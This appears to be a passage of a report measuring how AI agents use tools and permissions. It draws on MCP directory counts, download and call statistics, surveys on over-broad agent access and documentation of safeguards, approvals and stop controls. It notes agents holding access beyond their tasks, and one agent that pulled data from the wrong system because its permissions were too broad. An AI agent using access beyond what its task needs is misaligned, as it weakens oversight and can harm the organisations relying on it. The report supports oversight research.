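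*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the research lab of the AI company Cohere, describes a larger collection of 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, gathered from seven public directories in May 2026. The researchers matched each tool to the most similar task in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. A language model then judged that only 2.6% of the tools carry out their matched task from start to finish.

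This is consistent with Stein's 36%, because the two studies use different criteria. Stein counts a tool that creates a calendar entry as an action tool because it changes something. The same tool would probably fail Cohere's test, which excludes tools that handle one step of a process a person still coordinates. The researchers sorted the tools that failed into 1,136 categories of work, 693 of which described work smaller than a recorded task.

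The 2.6% figure is also a poor measure of how much work agents can do, because an agent can combine tools. The agent in the example can arrange a business trip by using a calendar, a fare search, a browser and a payment card together, though no single tool could do it alone.

Cohere calls the 2.6% a floor because companies also build private servers that no directory lists. Counting those servers can't lower the number of tools that carry out a whole task, but it would raise the share only if private tools do so more often than public ones. The researchers consider that plausible but couldn't check it.

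### Tools downloaded

Action tools make up a much larger share of downloads than of published tools. Stein searched two registries that programmers install software from and found download records for 3,854 of the servers. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million in a little over a year. The share going to action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

The institute's summary gives the starting share as 24%. Neither document explains the difference. The two also give slightly different counts of payment servers in January 2025, so they probably draw on different versions of the data.

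Tools for operating a browser or a whole computer account for much of the rise. General-purpose tools, which Stein defines as those that work in an open environment such as the web, make up 14.3% of published tools but 45.4% of downloads. A browser has no fixed list of operations, so it is hard to tell from these downloads what agents may do.

The download figures are an imperfect measure of use. They count installations, and each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server. If a programmer installs the calendar server and the agent only ever looks up free days, this is still counted as one use of each of the server's three action tools. A coding agent that sets up a fresh virtual machine every morning may download the same server each time, while installations from a copy stored on a company's own network are not counted.

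In one of the two registries, 13 servers account for 79% of all downloads, and in the other, 13 account for 43%. The overall share could shift noticeably if the classifier mislabeled one or two of these servers. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day.

### Calls made

A model's developer can directly count the tool calls its own models make. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's programming interface. The researchers could not read the underlying data because of privacy rules, so they had Claude classify each call from its context.

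Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These numbers are only partly reassuring. The 80% combines restricted permissions with human approval, so it doesn't show how many agents had narrow access. The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved.

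The 0.8% is a share of calls, and a task can take many calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task as long as the trip, with 43 calls, would include one about a third of the time:

43 × 0.008 ≈ 0.34

These actions surely aren't spread evenly across agents, since one that tidies code may never take one and one that answers customers may take several an hour. The researchers also couldn't reliably link calls from the same session, so the study can't show the combined effect of a series of calls that each look harmless. They couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones either. Some cryptocurrency trades, for example, may never have gone through.

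A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex.

The study also found that new Claude Code users let it run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work. Automatic approval removes a check on how an agent uses its permissions, though it doesn't give the agent new ones.

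Some agents start with too little access. In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials or access.

Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, mainly to find out whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. The study builds on the earlier work on autonomy.

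Two companies that connect agents to business software publish counts of their own traffic. Composio's *Agents @ Work* (2026) reports that 93% of agents' actions in the week before 18 November were reads, while 2.6% created something, 2.6% updated something and 2.0% deleted something. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, reports that its MCP server receives more than five million calls every working day and that nearly a third of them are writes. Both companies sell products that people have more reason to buy if agents are heavily used, and nobody outside the companies has checked the numbers.

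The type of work explains part of the gap. Composio also reports how many reads agents make for each write. If that number is r, the share of writes is 1 / (1 + r):

| Type of work | Reads per write | Share of writes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 1.8 | 36% |
| Documents and files | 5 | 17% |
| Code and issues | 6 | 14% |
| Tasks | 22 | 4% |
| Email | 44 | 2% |
| Calendars | 108 | 1% |

Atlassian's customers mostly use its software for tasks, issues and documents. Composio's figures would put writes for that kind of work at between 4% and 17%, still well below a third. The two companies may be counting different things. Composio counts each request to an app, so fetching a long list in ten parts counts as ten reads. Atlassian counts tool calls, and one call to its server can return a work item along with related documents and messages.

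Even Atlassian's figure is only about half of Stein's 65%. Several differences between downloads and calls could produce such a gap:

- An installation counts every tool on a server, while a call counts only the tool the agent used.
- Agents usually look several things up before they change anything, as in the 40 fare searches before one purchase.
- Stein classes browser control as action, but an agent may spend most of its clicks opening pages and reading them.
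- The users differ. Software tools dominate the downloads, whereas 44% of the people using Atlassian's server aren't on software teams.
- Atlassian runs its server on its own machines, so customers who connect to it don't download anything.

Counting calls shows what agents spend their time on, but it is a misleading measure of what they might do, because an agent that uses a permission in one request out of a hundred usually has it for the other ninety-nine as well.

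### Permissions held

The available evidence on permissions themselves is mostly surveys, and companies that sell access products pay for many of them. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells an identity management platform, commissioned the survey, according to *AI agents moving faster than security can handle* (Moyo, 2026).

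Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) gives the ways in which the respondents' organisations identify their agents:

| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An identity for the application or running program | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| An identity of the agent's own | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several methods. The 43% is the share of organisations with at least one agent on a shared account, not the share of agents that use one. An organisation with one agent on a shared account and fifty with their own identities would appear in both rows.

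Most respondents said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system, and most agreed agents often receive more access than their tasks need. At 43% of organisations, setting up credentials for a typical agent took one to ten days of engineering work, which may be one reason teams reuse an existing account.

The second survey was run by 1Password, which sells software for managing passwords and other credentials. It questioned 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), 40% of the developers gave agents access to systems and secrets that continued after the task had ended. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data that no one had approved. One respondent who runs IT operations described an agent that pulled data from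 the wrong system because its permissions were too broad, which led to inaccurate reports that took a while to trace.

Both sponsors sell a remedy for the problem their survey describes. That interest may have influenced which questions the surveys included and which results the sponsors publicised, though it doesn't make the answers false.

Self-reports also show only what staff know or believe about their agents' access, and staff may not know much. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 57% had moderate or high confidence that their agents' access was appropriately limited, even though most respondents thought agents often got too much access. Moyo reports that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell which actions came from agents. Those organisations are unlikely to know for sure what access their agents have used or what else they could have used.

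The surveys are more reliable about what respondents set up themselves. A developer who gives agents permanent access presumably knows it, but few people would know without checking how much unapproved data an agent can reach. To measure that, someone would have to compare the accounts and tokens agents hold with what their tasks required.

Still, the survey answers fit the other evidence. NIST reported in August that people commonly give agents their own passwords, and Microsoft described broad roles that nobody later narrows. Shared accounts and access that outlasts the task therefore seem to be common, but the exact percentages are much less certain. With 228 respondents, the 43% for shared accounts would have a margin of error of about six points even if the sample had been random.

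### What developers disclose

A customer could also try to find out from an agent's developer how the product limits access. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents for information about 30 widely used agents available by the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They did not test the agents.

The developers of eight agents describe limits on what the agents' tools may do, and the developers of nine describe isolating the agents, for example in a container or a virtual machine. For another nine agents, the researchers found no documented safeguards against harmful actions. Seven of the 13 agents built for business workflows let the customer set up safeguards, but their documents mention no isolation, so the business that deploys such an agent has to limit its access.

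Some of the remaining products may well have limits their developers don't describe. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public in 135 of 240 cases. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Missing documentation is still a problem, because customers can't account for limits they don't know about.

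Developers document approval requirements and ways to stop agents a little more often. Three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as signing in or paying. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that can run on their own do not. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once.

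The products differ widely in where agents work and when they need approval. ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with limited network access from its command line, and asks the user before a checkout. HubSpot's Breeze agents work mainly inside a company's own databases and tools. Their actions require approval by default, but a company can let an agent start automatically when data changes and run in the background without approval.

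*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers what developers say about limits, while *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examines how users set them, comparing five commercial agents with 21 research papers and open-source systems. The research systems often express permissions as formal rules and enforce them with ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. The commercial agents rarely do either, but most let users change or withdraw a permission after giving it, which few research systems allow.
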